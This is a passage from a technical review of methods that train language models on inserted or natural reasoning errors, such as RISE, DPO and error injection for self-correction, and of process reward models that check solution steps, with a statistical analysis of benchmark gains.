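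Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2-7B by supervised fine-tuning, which uses no wrong solutions. That model scored 87.8% on GSM8K and 59.1% on MATH. Its MATH score was 0.9 points higher than DPO's on full-solution pairs and 0.8 points lower than RISE's. The wrong solutions seem to have added little on mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning did much worse than RISE on logic puzzles and code, so there may be other reasons to prefer RISE.

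Step-DPO, which uses natural errors, is the closest competing method that starts from the same model. Xu and colleagues report that it scores 55.8% on MATH with Qwen2-7B, 4.1 points below RISE, while the two score almost the same on GSM8K. With Qwen2-72B, Step-DPO leads on MATH by 70.8% to 69.8%. RISE is cheaper, but these results do not show that inserted errors are better than natural ones at every model size.

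Scores from different research groups are even harder to compare. Lin measured 54.2% on MATH for Qwen2-7B before training, 2.0 points above the starting score here, and the scores for Qwen2.5-7B from Rao and colleagues and the RISE experiments differed by 27 points. Anand and colleagues warn in their survey that apparent gains in reasoning may come from prompting or benchmark structure instead of better reasoning. Comparisons are most reliable when one group runs both methods with the same prompt and grader.

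### The sampling error on 5,000 problems

The MATH test set is a sample of the many problems of that kind that somebody could have written. With another sample, each model's score would be slightly different. If two models have true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each answers its own random set of $n$ problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

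For Qwen2-7B after DPO (58.2%) and after RISE (59.9%), this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.582 \times 0.418 + 0.599 \times 0.401}{5000}} = 0.0098,$$

or about one percentage point. Two equally good models would differ by more than two standard errors only about 5% of the time, so two points is a reasonable threshold for taking a difference on MATH seriously.

Qwen2-7B's total gain of 7.7 points is nearly eight standard errors, and Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 2.7 points also passes the threshold. The gains of about one point for the two largest models fall short of it, as does RISE's 1.7-point lead over DPO on Qwen2-7B. That lead is still suggestive, because most of its 95% interval, which runs from about −0.2 to 3.6, is above zero. The 0.06-point lead on Qwen2.5-7B is negligible, at three problems out of 5,000.

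Smaller tests are much noisier. On AQuA, which has only 254 questions, Qwen2-7B gained 3.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.5. These gains amount to 8 and 14 questions, and the standard error is more than four points. On Odyssey-MATH, the standard error is about 3.5 points for a model that solves half the problems, so Qwen2-72B's gain of 3.7 points is no more reliable.

The five comparisons on MATH are more convincing together than separately. RISE is ahead in all of them, by 0.9 points on average. If the edited pairs made no difference and each result were an independent coin toss, RISE would lead in all five only one time in 32. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the comparisons use the same test problems and two of them share a starting model. Still, the edited pairs probably help a little, unless extra training alone explains the lead.

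### Comparing answers to the same problems

The formula above assumes that the two models answered different problems, but they answered the same ones, which allows a much more sensitive test. Many problems are easy enough for both models or too hard for either. These don't affect the difference in accuracy, which depends only on the problems that exactly one model solves.

Let $b$ be the number of problems that only RISE's model solves and $c$ the number that only DPO's model solves. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

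$$\frac{\sqrt{\,b + c - (b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}.$$

A lead of 1.7 points means that $b - c$ is 85. How strong this evidence is depends on $b + c$, the total number of problems on which the models differ:

| Problems only one model solves | Standard error, in points | 1.7 points in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| 48% | 0.98 | 1.7 |

The last row assumes that whether one model solves a problem is independent of whether the other does. Two models trained from the same starting point, partly on the same pairs, surely agree more often than that. The lead on Qwen2-7B would therefore probably be significant in a paired test, but Xu and colleagues report only total scores, which are not enough to recover $b$ and $c$. The 0.06-point difference on Qwen2.5-7B would not be significant even in a paired test, because the standard error would be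 0.2 points even if the models differed on only 100 problems.

Two cases from a different experiment show what such a test counts. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B's answers before and after training on 188 problems that the model had failed but a search had solved. One test problem asks for the largest $b$ for which the roots of $x^2 + bx + 18 = 0$ are in the ratio 2:1. Before training, the model answered $-3\sqrt{6}$, apparently because it took the product of the roots $2r$ and $r$ to be $3r^2$ and overlooked negative roots. After training, it wrote $2r^2$, considered both signs and correctly answered 9. On another problem, its answer changed from right to wrong. A paired comparison with the untrained model counts one gain and one loss, which cancel. A simpler training method produced the same two changes, so neither problem would count in a comparison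 between the two trained models.

### One training run per setting

A paired test accounts for variation from the choice of problems, but not for randomness in training. Because RISE involves many random choices, a second run would produce a different model. Xu and colleagues trained one model per setting, so they did not directly measure how much accuracy varies between runs.

The ablations allow an estimate of how much scores would vary across repeated runs. They include ten versions of Qwen2-7B trained on full-solution pairs plus one edited pair per problem, which differ in the edit-distance threshold, the mixture of errors, the prompts or the log-likelihood term. Their MATH scores range from 58.6 to 59.9, with a mean of 59.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The estimate is rough because some of this spread must come from the different settings.

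All ten versions of RISE scored above the 58.2 that DPO reached without edited pairs, so RISE's lead is unlikely to have come from one lucky run of RISE, although the DPO run may have been unlucky. The size of the lead is less certain, because the standard version's 59.9 is the highest of the ten scores. It is about 0.6 points above their average, which is typical for the best of ten runs that differ only by chance, with this spread. Xu and colleagues report the ablations on the same test problems as their main results, and if they used those scores to choose the standard settings, 59.9 is too high an estimate. The average of the ten scores is 1.1 points above DPO's. Excluding the three versions in which one type of error dominated, which may really be worse, raises the lead to 1.3 points.

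With the same correction, the average version of RISE scores only 0.2 points higher on MATH than supervised fine-tuning, or 0.4 points higher without those three versions. Neither lead is large enough to say that RISE is better at mathematics than a model that only imitated correct solutions.

Greedy decoding adds more uncertainty. It makes a model's answer repeatable, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model writes, and with it the rest of the solution. Averaging over several sampled solutions to each problem makes the score less dependent on these near ties.

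### What else could raise the score

Part of Qwen2-7B's gain may come from a change of format. Every solution in the training data began with the "Step 1" prefix. Xu and colleagues print two solutions by models trained with RISE and two by the same models before training, and only the trained models' solutions have numbered steps. If the untrained models were tested without the prefix, adding one line to the prompt might have produced some of the improvement.

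The results from edited pairs suggest that format doesn't explain the whole gain. Both versions of an edited step have the same layout, so the DPO loss does little to change the model's layout, yet training on edited pairs alone raised Qwen2-7B to 58.1% on MATH. The log-likelihood term could still have taught the model some of the format. Testing the untrained model with the prefix would settle the question with little compute.

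Final-answer grading can also count a gain when both models' solutions contain mistakes. On the problem about the maximum of 4(x + 7)(2 − x), the trained Qwen2-7B apparently ended with a false calculation but still gave the right answer. The untrained model made its mistake earlier, getting the signs wrong when it expanded the product. It then correctly calculated 25 − 50 − 56 = −81 and gave −81 as its answer. The grader marks only the untrained model's solution wrong, so it counts the problem as a gain.

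The trained model's solution is still the better of the two, since it is correct up to the last calculation. But someone has to read the solutions to learn whether training reduced false steps as well as wrong answers.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Researchers now more often improve mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Among the papers Anand and colleagues selected for their survey, those on reinforcement learning for reasoning rose from 8 in 2024 to 20 in 2025. In this method, the model attempts a problem, a program compares the final answer with the answer key, and training makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. The model then makes new attempts with its updated weights, so the wrong solutions are on-policy throughout training, whereas RISE prepares all its pairs before training starts.

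Models also learn from mistakes in this kind of training. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the benefit comes from those mistakes. They gave each right solution a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1, then trained separate models on only the right solutions or only the wrong ones. They used the 7,500 problems in MATH's training set, with eight attempts at each problem per round.

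To score the models they used Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled solutions to a problem are right, an unbiased estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Pass@1 measures how reliable a single attempt is. Pass@k for a large $k$ shows whether the model can still find a correct solution in $k$ attempts, and it falls if training makes the model repeat one approach. With two correct solutions out of eight, Pass@1 is 0.25 and Pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79.

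Training on wrong solutions alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's Pass@$k$ at almost every $k$ up to 256, and its Pass@1 was comparable to that of models trained with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that use both right and wrong solutions. Training on right solutions alone also raised Pass@1, but with more than eight attempts the model did worse than before training. The contrast was greater with Qwen3-4B, where training on wrong solutions alone gave a Pass@1 of 94.0% on MATH, against 93.9% for GRPO, while training on right solutions alone brought no improvement.

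The Qwen3-4B result partly reflects abilities the model already had. In its "thinking" mode, the model reasons at length before answering and reaches 94.5% on MATH without further training. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode off, and they describe penalizing wrong solutions as refining existing knowledge rather than teaching new behaviour.

Their analysis of the gradient explains why this can work. Suppose the model gives a sampled wrong token a probability of $\pi$. The penalty lowers that token's score in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)$ and raises the score of every other token $v$ in proportion to $\pi\,\pi_v$, where $\pi_v$ is that token's own probability. In the café problem, the model gives a probability of 0.70 to the correct 210, 0.10 to the wrong 220 and 0.20 to everything else. When the model writes 220, the penalty lowers its score by 0.09 units and raises the score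 of 210 by 0.07 and the rest by 0.02 in total. The score of 210 rises most because 210 already had the highest probability. If another wrong number had been the most probable, its score would have risen most, at least until the model wrote that number and was penalised for it too. The analysis covers only the scores at a single position, so it leaves out the shared weights that can cause likelihood displacement.

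Zhu and colleagues used whole solutions with natural errors, so their results are evidence for training against wrong solutions in general, not for inserting errors. An error that a model makes once in a thousand attempts has almost no influence on their training because the model rarely samples it. RISE gives such an error its own training pair. That could waste training on mistakes the model would not make, or it could correct rare mistakes that ordinary sampling misses. Neither group tested which effect is larger.

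A gain from RISE on an untrained model also does not imply a gain on top of reinforcement learning. When Di and colleagues added DPO with plausible wrong solutions after reinforcement learning, the average improvement was about half a point. Xu and colleagues also tested only models that write fairly short solutions. A model that reasons at length and rechecks its work may correct its slips later and so gain less from learning to avoid them.

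### A fair comparison

A fair test of the inserted errors needs only one small model. Qwen2-7B would allow a direct comparison with the published scores, and four versions of it would separate the main explanations:

| Version | Training data per problem | What a lead for RISE would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the "Step 1" prefix | None | The gain is more than a change of format |
| Supervised fine-tuning | One right solution | Wrong text adds something to imitation |
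| DPO with natural errors | Two full-solution pairs | Inserted errors beat further natural ones |
| RISE | One full-solution pair and one edited pair | |

Giving the DPO version a second pair removes RISE's advantage in the number of pairs. If a problem has only one wrong attempt, that attempt can appear twice, with a different right attempt each time. The procedure would then be as follows:

1. Set aside 500 training problems, and use them to choose the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of passes. Try the same number of settings for each method, and leave the MATH test set alone until the end.
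2. Train each version five times, drawing new pairs and a new data order each time.
3. Sample eight solutions to every MATH test problem from each model, with the same prompt, temperature and grader.
4. For each problem, subtract the share of solutions that the DPO models got right from the share that the RISE models got right. The average of these differences is the effect of the inserted errors. Their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{5000}$ gives the standard error due to the choice of problems.
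5. Compare the scores of the five runs within each version to see how much training itself varies.
6. Read 100 right-answer solutions from each version, without knowing which model wrote them, and count the false steps.

Five runs should be enough to detect a difference of one point. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, as the ablations suggest, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 0.4 × √(2/5), or 0.25 points, from training alone. Using only 500 test problems to save computing time would be a mistake, because with one greedy solution per problem and models whose results differ on a tenth of the problems, the paired standard error would be 1.4 points, larger than the one-point difference.

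A quicker check requires no training, because the official code repository, *RISE*, by kaishxu, lists a trained RISE-Qwen2-7B for download. Running that model and the original Qwen2-7B on MATH with the same prefix would show how much of the 7.7 points remains when both write in numbered steps. It would not show what the inserted errors contribute, since the downloadable model was trained on both kinds of pair.

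If RISE and the DPO version with two natural pairs turn out equally accurate, inserted errors could still be useful for stronger models, which make few errors of their own. But RISE as published drops the problems that a model always gets right. A version for stronger models would have to keep them, although Xu and colleagues suspect that training on such problems does harm.

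## Testing whether the model notices errors

Higher accuracy on MATH leaves open whether training on inserted errors teaches a model to notice mistakes in a solution it reads. It helps to separate four skills, here with the café problem:

- Avoiding an error means writing 6 × 35 = 210 when solving the problem.
- Ranking means giving the step with 210 a higher probability than the same step with 220.
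- Recognizing an error means reading a solution that contains 220 and saying that the step is wrong.
- Correcting it means then writing 210.

A model can have one of these skills without the others. It may rank the correct 210 above the incorrect 220 and still write some other number more than half the time. It may also rank 210 first and still answer "yes" when asked whether 220 is right, because it assigns a separate probability to that answer. A model that calls every step wrong catches every error, but it is useless as a checker because it also rejects every correct step.

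### RISE's errors by type

To measure how well their models avoid errors, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a problem, the reference answer and a model's solution, and asked it to find the first error and name its type. They did this on MATH for three versions of Qwen2-7B: one with no further training, one trained with DPO on full-solution pairs, and one trained with RISE. The RISE version made fewer errors of the five targeted types than the DPO version, and only RISE reduced wrong substitutions and omitted terms. Other errors, mainly misunderstandings of a problem or a concept, became more frequent after both kinds of training, though the increase was slightly smaller after RISE.

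The accuracy scores allow a rough estimate of these changes. Untrained Qwen2-7B got about 2,390 of the 5,000 MATH problems wrong. If 75% of those failures began with a targeted error, there were about 1,790 such failures. After RISE, the model got 2,005 problems wrong, about 385 fewer. Since other errors became more frequent, targeted errors must have fallen by more than 385, or over a fifth, provided that GPT-4o counted one error for each wrong solution.

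The rise in misunderstandings could come from how errors were counted rather than from training confusing the model. GPT-4o reported only the first error in each solution, so a solution with a miscalculation in step 2 and a misreading of the problem in step 4 counts as a miscalculation. If training removes the miscalculation, the same solution counts as a misunderstanding.

The smaller differences are also uncertain because GPT-4o makes mistakes. It classified 46 of 50 solutions correctly in the hand check, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 81% to 97%. At an error rate of 8%, GPT-4o would misclassify about 160 of 2,000 wrong solutions, while the RISE version has only 85 fewer wrong solutions than the DPO version. If GPT-4o makes the same kinds of mistake on both models, much of the effect on the comparison cancels out, but nobody has checked this.

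GPT-4o did all the error detection and Qwen2-7B only wrote solutions, so these results are not evidence that RISE's models detect errors. Training may have made the right number more probable as the model wrote, or the model may have learned to check its work silently. The counts would look the same either way. If the minus sign in −81 was not a misprint, the trained model changed the sign without comment in its solution to the problem about the maximum of 4(x + 7)(2 − x), which hints at the first explanation.

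### Ranking a right answer above a wrong one

Although DPO trains on pairs of answers, it may not teach a model to rank them well. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that most of the publicly available preference-tuned models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one.

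The DPO loss can fall substantially without changing which answer the model ranks higher, because it depends on how the probabilities change relative to the reference model. Suppose that in the café problem the reference model gives the correct answer, 210, a probability of 0.10 and the incorrect answer, 220, a probability of 0.70. Training moves these to 0.20 and 0.50. With $\beta$ at 0.4, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.508, but 220 is still two and a half times as likely as 210.

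Chen and colleagues work out how low the loss must go. Let $c$ be the wrong answer's lead over the right one in log-probability under the reference model, and let $m$ be the right answer's lead over the wrong one under the trained model. The gap between the two log ratios is then $m + c$, so the DPO loss on the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m + c)\big).$$

The trained model ranks the pair correctly when $m$ is at least zero, which happens exactly when the loss is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. In the example, $c$ is log 7, so the loss must fall to 0.378 or lower. For long answers, $c$ is a sum of differences over many tokens, so it can be much larger. If $c$ is 20, the loss must fall to about 0.0003.

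Preference training rarely corrects a model's wrong rankings. Chen and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with a large set of human preferences between dialogue responses, using three random seeds for each model. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss on held-out data reached its minimum when training had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings that were wrong at the start. Training mostly widened the gap between responses in pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

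RISE's edited pairs are easier to rank correctly than ordinary preference pairs. In ordinary pairs the chosen answer is often longer, and length alone lowers its probability, whereas RISE's two steps have almost the same length. The model also wrote the chosen step itself, so it probably preferred that step to the edited version before training. If it gives the chosen 210 a probability of 0.70 and the edited 220 a probability of 0.10, for example, it already ranks the pair correctly. High ranking accuracy on RISE's own pairs would therefore be weak evidence of what the model learned.

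Natural errors are harder for the model to notice than inserted ones because, under greedy decoding, it must have preferred the wrong token at the first point where a wrong solution departs from the right one. RISE evidently reversed some of these preferences, since many wrong answers became right in the greedy solutions that Xu and colleagues graded. The fraction it reversed is unknown. Results from dialogue may be too pessimistic for math, because human judges often disagree about which response is better, whereas a calculation such as 6 × 35 has one answer.

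A model that gets better at ranking responses also does not necessarily write better ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ranking accuracy and the rate at which a judge preferred the model's responses rose together early in training. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the preference rate fell. Hamdan and Yuret's more recent Likra made ranking an explicit goal, but its score is only used to choose between supplied answers, which doesn't require finding the faulty step in any of them.

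### Teaching a model to stop and correct itself

Wu and colleagues' study of synthetic error injection is the most direct test of recognition and correction. The idea came from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on good driving drifted towards the edge of its lane because its training data never showed how to get back. Engineers solved this by randomly shifting the camera view during training and teaching the model to steer back to the centre. Wu and colleagues wanted to do the same with reasoning by inserting an error into a solution and training the model to recover.

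The experiments used three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. The two tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles that can be completed by repeatedly filling a cell with only one possible digit. For each model and task, one version was trained on correct solutions alone, and a second on a mixture in which 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% contained one to four injected errors.

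A program replaced each selected step with an incorrect version, the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake", and then the original, correct step. For example, one step in the multiplication 1234 × 5678 adds 9872 and 86380 to get 96252. The program first wrote the sum as 106252, as if the model had carried a 1 by mistake. The loss covered the sentence and the correct step but not the incorrect one, which served only as context.

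Wu and colleagues designed the injector to imitate natural errors. They trained models on correct solutions, read the mistakes those models made in multiplication, and wrote six rules to reproduce them. Half of the errors in addition steps were missing or extra carries. The others changed one or two digits or added a small random number to the result. Wu and colleagues tuned the mixture of errors on a fourth model, Gemma-2-2B. In Sudoku, half of the errors were illegal moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had more than one possible digit. Training on illegal moves alone did not teach the models to correct themselves.

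Wu and colleagues measured recognition by cutting off a solution just after its first error and having the model continue. They counted the error as recognized if the model's next step was the sentence admitting a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that was right. Some of the errors came from the injector and others from the version of the model trained only on correct solutions.

In multiplication, Qwen recognized all injected errors and corrected 99%, but it recognized 78% of natural errors and corrected 40%. Gemma's recognition rate in multiplication fell from 83% on injected errors to 20% on natural ones, and Qwen's in Sudoku fell from 94% to 8%. Sampling at higher temperatures made little difference to correction, and giving the correction more weight in the loss did not help Qwen in multiplication.

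Accuracy improved less than Wu and colleagues had hoped. In multiplication, error injection added less than five percentage points for every model. Qwen had little room to improve because it already got 92% right without error injection, but that can't explain Llama's small gain, since Llama started at 2%. In Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained roughly ten points and Gemma gained nothing.

The Sudoku gain for Qwen is odd. If the model recognizes only 8% of its errors, correcting all of those could fix at most 8% of its failed solutions, adding less than ten points. Part of the gain must come from something other than self-correction, or from corrections the test didn't count because the model made them several steps later. The models may have become better at avoiding errors after training on so many of them.

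### Why realistic errors were not enough

Wu and colleagues checked whether the injected errors were realistic for multiplication. They took 100 solutions with natural errors from each model, stopped each one just before the error, and drew 10,000 errors from the injector at that point. The injector reproduced the exact text of 95.3% of Qwen's errors, 99.0% of Gemma's and 96.0% of Llama's. For 70% of Qwen's errors, it gave the exact mistake a probability above 15%.

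Wu and colleagues did not check how well the injector covered the models' own errors in Sudoku, where recognition fell furthest. Qwen's drop from 94% to 8% could therefore reflect errors that the injector never produced. Gemma's drop in multiplication is better evidence, since the injector covered nearly all its errors. Even there, the models saw their own errors during training less often than the coverage suggests. Wu and colleagues report about 100,000 injected errors in training, but the settings they list imply about 20,000 (10,000 updates with four solutions each, and an average of 2.5 errors in a fifth of the solutions), spread over many different problems.

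Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on context in a way that their injector did not capture. One reason may be where the errors occur. The injector picked steps at random, and the model could do most of these steps correctly, so it only needed to recompute a step and compare the results to recognize an injected error. Natural errors occur at steps that the model gets wrong, so recomputing one may give the same wrong number and make the error look correct.

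The failed corrections fit this account, because even when a model recognized a mistake, it often wrote the same wrong step again. Wu and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to compute a result and to check one as two separate processes, without learning to use the check to change the computation. It is unclear how often models repeated the error. In multiplication, the paper says, Qwen did so in 25% of the cases where it failed to correct an error. Out of 1,000 natural errors, Qwen failed to correct 600, so it would have repeated 150. But it recognized 380 of those 600, so repetition would account for only about two-fifths of the recognized errors that it failed to fix. Elsewhere, the paper says that this happened almost always.

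The experiment also did not account for false alarms. Wu and colleagues did not penalize a model for announcing a mistake after a correct step, as long as the step it then proposed was right, so a model that announced mistakes freely would have scored well on recognition. The low rates on natural errors show that the models did not announce mistakes after every step, but they might have announced them more often after unusual-looking numbers, which injected errors tend to contain.

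### What carries over to preference training

RISE has the same problem with context. It inserts errors into steps that the model got right, so the model learns to prefer 210 to 220 where it already preferred 210. As with Wu and colleagues, this helps at steps where the model prefers 220 only if the training generalizes to them. Their experiment suggests that matching the text of natural errors will not guarantee that it does.

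However, models can learn to avoid errors from injected errors more easily than they can learn to correct them. A model that has already written 220 must recognize that the number may be wrong, compute the product again and get a different result. RISE instead trains the model not to write the wrong number in the first place, with a loss that directly lowers the probability of the wrong step. Wu and colleagues masked the wrong step, so their loss didn't lower its probability. RISE also adds full-solution pairs with natural errors, but Qwen2-7B improved on MATH even when Xu and colleagues trained it on edited pairs alone, so some of what it learned from them transferred to new problems.

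The failure to teach self-correction is therefore weak evidence that RISE will fail to reduce errors, but it is a good reason not to assume that RISE also teaches models to recognize them. Wu and colleagues trained recognition explicitly, and it still transferred badly, even though their training covered nearly every type of natural error in multiplication.

### Training on the model's current errors

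Wu and colleagues think their result helps explain why reinforcement learning has been more successful at teaching self-correction. A well-known example is SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model attempts a problem, revises its attempt, and gets a reward based on whether the answer is right, so the errors it has to correct are ones it has just made. As in the injection experiment, the wrong text serves as context, but no program has to guess what the errors will look like, and the model does not have to imitate a fixed correction.

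Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, show how quickly a model's old errors stop representing its current ones. They trained models to critique solutions over three rounds, and had the model from each round judge the solutions from all three. After the third round, Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged 32.5% of the second round's solutions but only 24.8% of its own. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, the figures were 27.8% and 20.1%.

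They attribute the drop to the mismatch between old errors and new ones. That is probably only part of the reason, because every critic did worst on the third round's solutions. The first-round Qwen critic, for example, did worse on them (19.6%) than on its own round's solutions (25.1%). As a model improves, it stops making the errors that are easiest to find. The third-round critic was the best of the three on the third round's solutions.

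Their own method, SCOP, has the model write a solution, a critique and several corrections, all with its current weights. The critique's reward is the share of corrections that reach the right answer, so it is 0.75 if six of eight are right. A critique that finds an error without helping to fix it therefore gets little reward. A rule subtracts 1 from the reward if the critique contains invented claims.

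Bao and colleagues also trained the same two base models with SCoRe and with methods that prepare critiques in advance. The scores below are average accuracies on four mathematics tests after the models revised their answers.

| Method | Errors used in training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-SFT | Sampled once, before training | 60.2 | 72.3 |
| Critic-CoT | Sampled anew in each of three rounds | 63.4 | 74.8 |
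| SCoRe | The current model's | 63.0 | 73.9 |
| SCOP | The current model's | 68.8 | 78.4 |

SCoRe beats training on a fixed set of errors, as Wu and colleagues would predict, but it does slightly worse than Critic-CoT, which uses supervised learning and refreshes the errors only between rounds. Training on the model's current errors therefore helps but does not fully explain the results, and SCOP's lead over SCoRe must come largely from its more detailed rewards. However, these scores are for final answers, which depend on both the quality of the first attempt and the ability to revise it, so they do not measure error recognition separately.

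### How ProcessBench scores a checker

A separate model can also do the checking. A process reward model, or PRM, gives every step of a solution a score, and a user can treat a low score as a warning. Researchers commonly test such models on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions written by language models in which people have marked the first wrong step. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes the task: the checker must name the earliest error or conclude that there is none. The final score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies,

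$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{err}}\,a_{\text{corr}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{corr}}},$$

where $a_{\text{err}}$ is the share of faulty solutions in which the checker names the right step, and $a_{\text{corr}}$ is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A checker that accepts everything gets 0% and 100%, so its F1 is zero. With 60% and 90%, the F1 is 72%, a little below the ordinary average of 75%.

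ProcessBench contains natural errors, so it is a good test for checkers trained on inserted ones. Finding an error is usually harder than confirming that a solution is correct. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a language model used as a judge had fairly low accuracy on faulty solutions, and its accuracy fell as the problems got harder.

### Checkers trained on inserted errors

In *FG-PRM*, Li, Luo and Du (2024) train a separate checker for each of six types of error, including miscalculations, contradictions of earlier steps and invented facts. They begin with correct solutions and ask Llama-3-70B whether a step could contain a certain type of error. If so, the model writes a faulty version of the step, guided by instructions and two examples. Asking this first avoids a weakness of RISE, which prompts for a miscalculation even in a step without numbers.

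To test the checkers on natural errors, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT solve problems from MATH, and five specialists in language processing labelled the mistakes, with 50 solutions for each error type. They say the results closely matched those on inserted errors, but there were differences. On inserted errors, FG-PRM beat ChatGPT and Claude (the older GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) at detecting four types, including miscalculations. On natural errors, they claim a consistent lead for only two types, steps that contradict the problem and steps that contradict earlier steps, which leaves out miscalculations, the most common errors in RISE's models.

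FG-PRM misses an error in one of Li and colleagues' own examples. A solution calculates the surface area of a box with edges of 5, 7 and 11 units as 74 + 154 + 110 = 338. The first number should be 70, since 2 × 5 × 7 = 70, but FG-PRM gives this step a score of 0.87, which counts as correct. Li and colleagues present the example as a success because FG-PRM flags the next step, which is also wrong.

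FG-PRM does help to choose among solutions. Llama-3-70B wrote 64 solutions to each MATH problem, and FG-PRM, built on Llama-3-8B, picked one. This gave 58% accuracy, compared with 48% for taking the most common answer and 54% for a checker trained on the same inserted errors with only the labels right and wrong. Naming the type of error therefore seems to help here, although choosing the type made little difference in RISE. Choosing a good solution is easier than locating an error, because a checker can do it by preferring solutions that look sound overall. The ProcessBench paper, which came out shortly after FG-PRM, does not report a score for it.

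### A generator that tries to fool the checker

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a generator and a critic, and the inserted errors change as the critic improves. The generator rewrites a correct step so that it is wrong, and the critic judges whether a step is right. If the critic catches the error, it gets a reward of +1 and the generator gets −1. If the critic misses it, the rewards are reversed.

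The generator could win by making harmless edits, so Chen and colleagues test each edit by its consequences. A language model finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the edited one. The edit counts as an error only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none from the edited step do. This check would discard the change from 210 + 60 = 270 to 60 + 210 = 270, which RISE's filter accepts. The check is also strict, and only 21.5% of the first generator's edits and 33.6% of the last generator's made the solver fail. These figures are hard to compare with the "almost certainly" of Xu and colleagues, because a real error isn't counted if the solver can recover from it.

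SPC's generator and critic both begin with supervised training on PRM800K, a dataset of steps labelled by people, despite the claim in the abstract that SPC eliminates manual labelling of steps. The game between them then adds examples without new manual labels. It works only if the players are well matched. When the generator beat the critic just 13.2% of the time, another round of training lowered the critic's score on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. When the same generator played against an earlier critic instead, the score rose to 77.7%.

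Before the game, the critic had scored 70.8%. Chen and colleagues take equal numbers of right and wrong steps from ProcessBench and ask about one step at a time, so guessing gives 50%. None of these scores is the usual F1. On this version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, scored 75.2% and GPT-4o scored 70.1%.

On two other collections of human-labelled steps, PRM800K and DeltaBench, they report right and wrong steps separately:

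| Test | Accuracy on | Before the game | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Wrong steps | 74.2 | 76.9 |
| PRM800K | Right steps | 67.8 | 74.8 |
| DeltaBench | Wrong steps | 64.0 | 52.8 |
| DeltaBench | Right steps | 45.9 | 68.2 |

Most of the gain on PRM800K came from fewer false alarms. On DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models, the entire gain came from fewer false alarms, and the critic missed more errors than before. The average still rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, and a critic that raises fewer false alarms may well be more useful. But the average alone does not show that the game failed to consistently teach the critic to notice more natural errors.

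### Newer checkers

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a similar contest, in which a generator learns to make errors that a PRM misses while the PRM learns to catch them. Models guided by this PRM were 3.4 points more accurate than those guided by the strongest other PRM, and 5.3 points more accurate on problems unlike those in training. These gains suggest the PRM is useful, but, as with FG-PRM, guiding a solver is a different task from locating errors.

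Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, make the inserted errors more exact. They start with a chain of formal logic that a program has verified, and insert an error into one step. The program then recomputes all later steps from the wrong result, so that a model checking the reasoning can't find the error by looking for a sudden inconsistency further on. The program also confirms that the faulty step does not follow from the steps before it, which would reject a mere reordering of a sum. Finally, they translate the chain into ordinary language.

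But recomputing the later steps can leave other clues. If the first step of the café solution says 220 instead of 210, the later steps become 280 oranges, then 262, and finally 65.5 glasses. A checker might learn to flag the half glass without checking 6 × 35. Chi and Wang report better selection among eight solutions to logic problems, but describe the transfer to mathematics as preliminary.

Checkers can also be trained without human labels or inserted errors. The checker in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* learns from a language model's own judgments. On ProcessBench, its F1 is higher than a language-model judge's by 8 points on GSM8K problems and 14 points on olympiad problems. Much of this gain comes from finding more errors, with accuracy on faulty solutions 13 points higher on the olympiad problems and 15 points higher on another competition set.

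Detailed labels still seem to give the best results. In a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the highest overall score on ProcessBench, and it had much more step-by-step supervision than the others. A checker trained on automatically guessed labels had a very low F1. Inserted errors have reliable labels if somebody verifies them, so training on them should avoid that failure. But a reliable label for an unrealistic error may be less useful than a slightly noisy label for a natural one. A fair comparison would require training the same model on equal numbers of each.

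### A detection test

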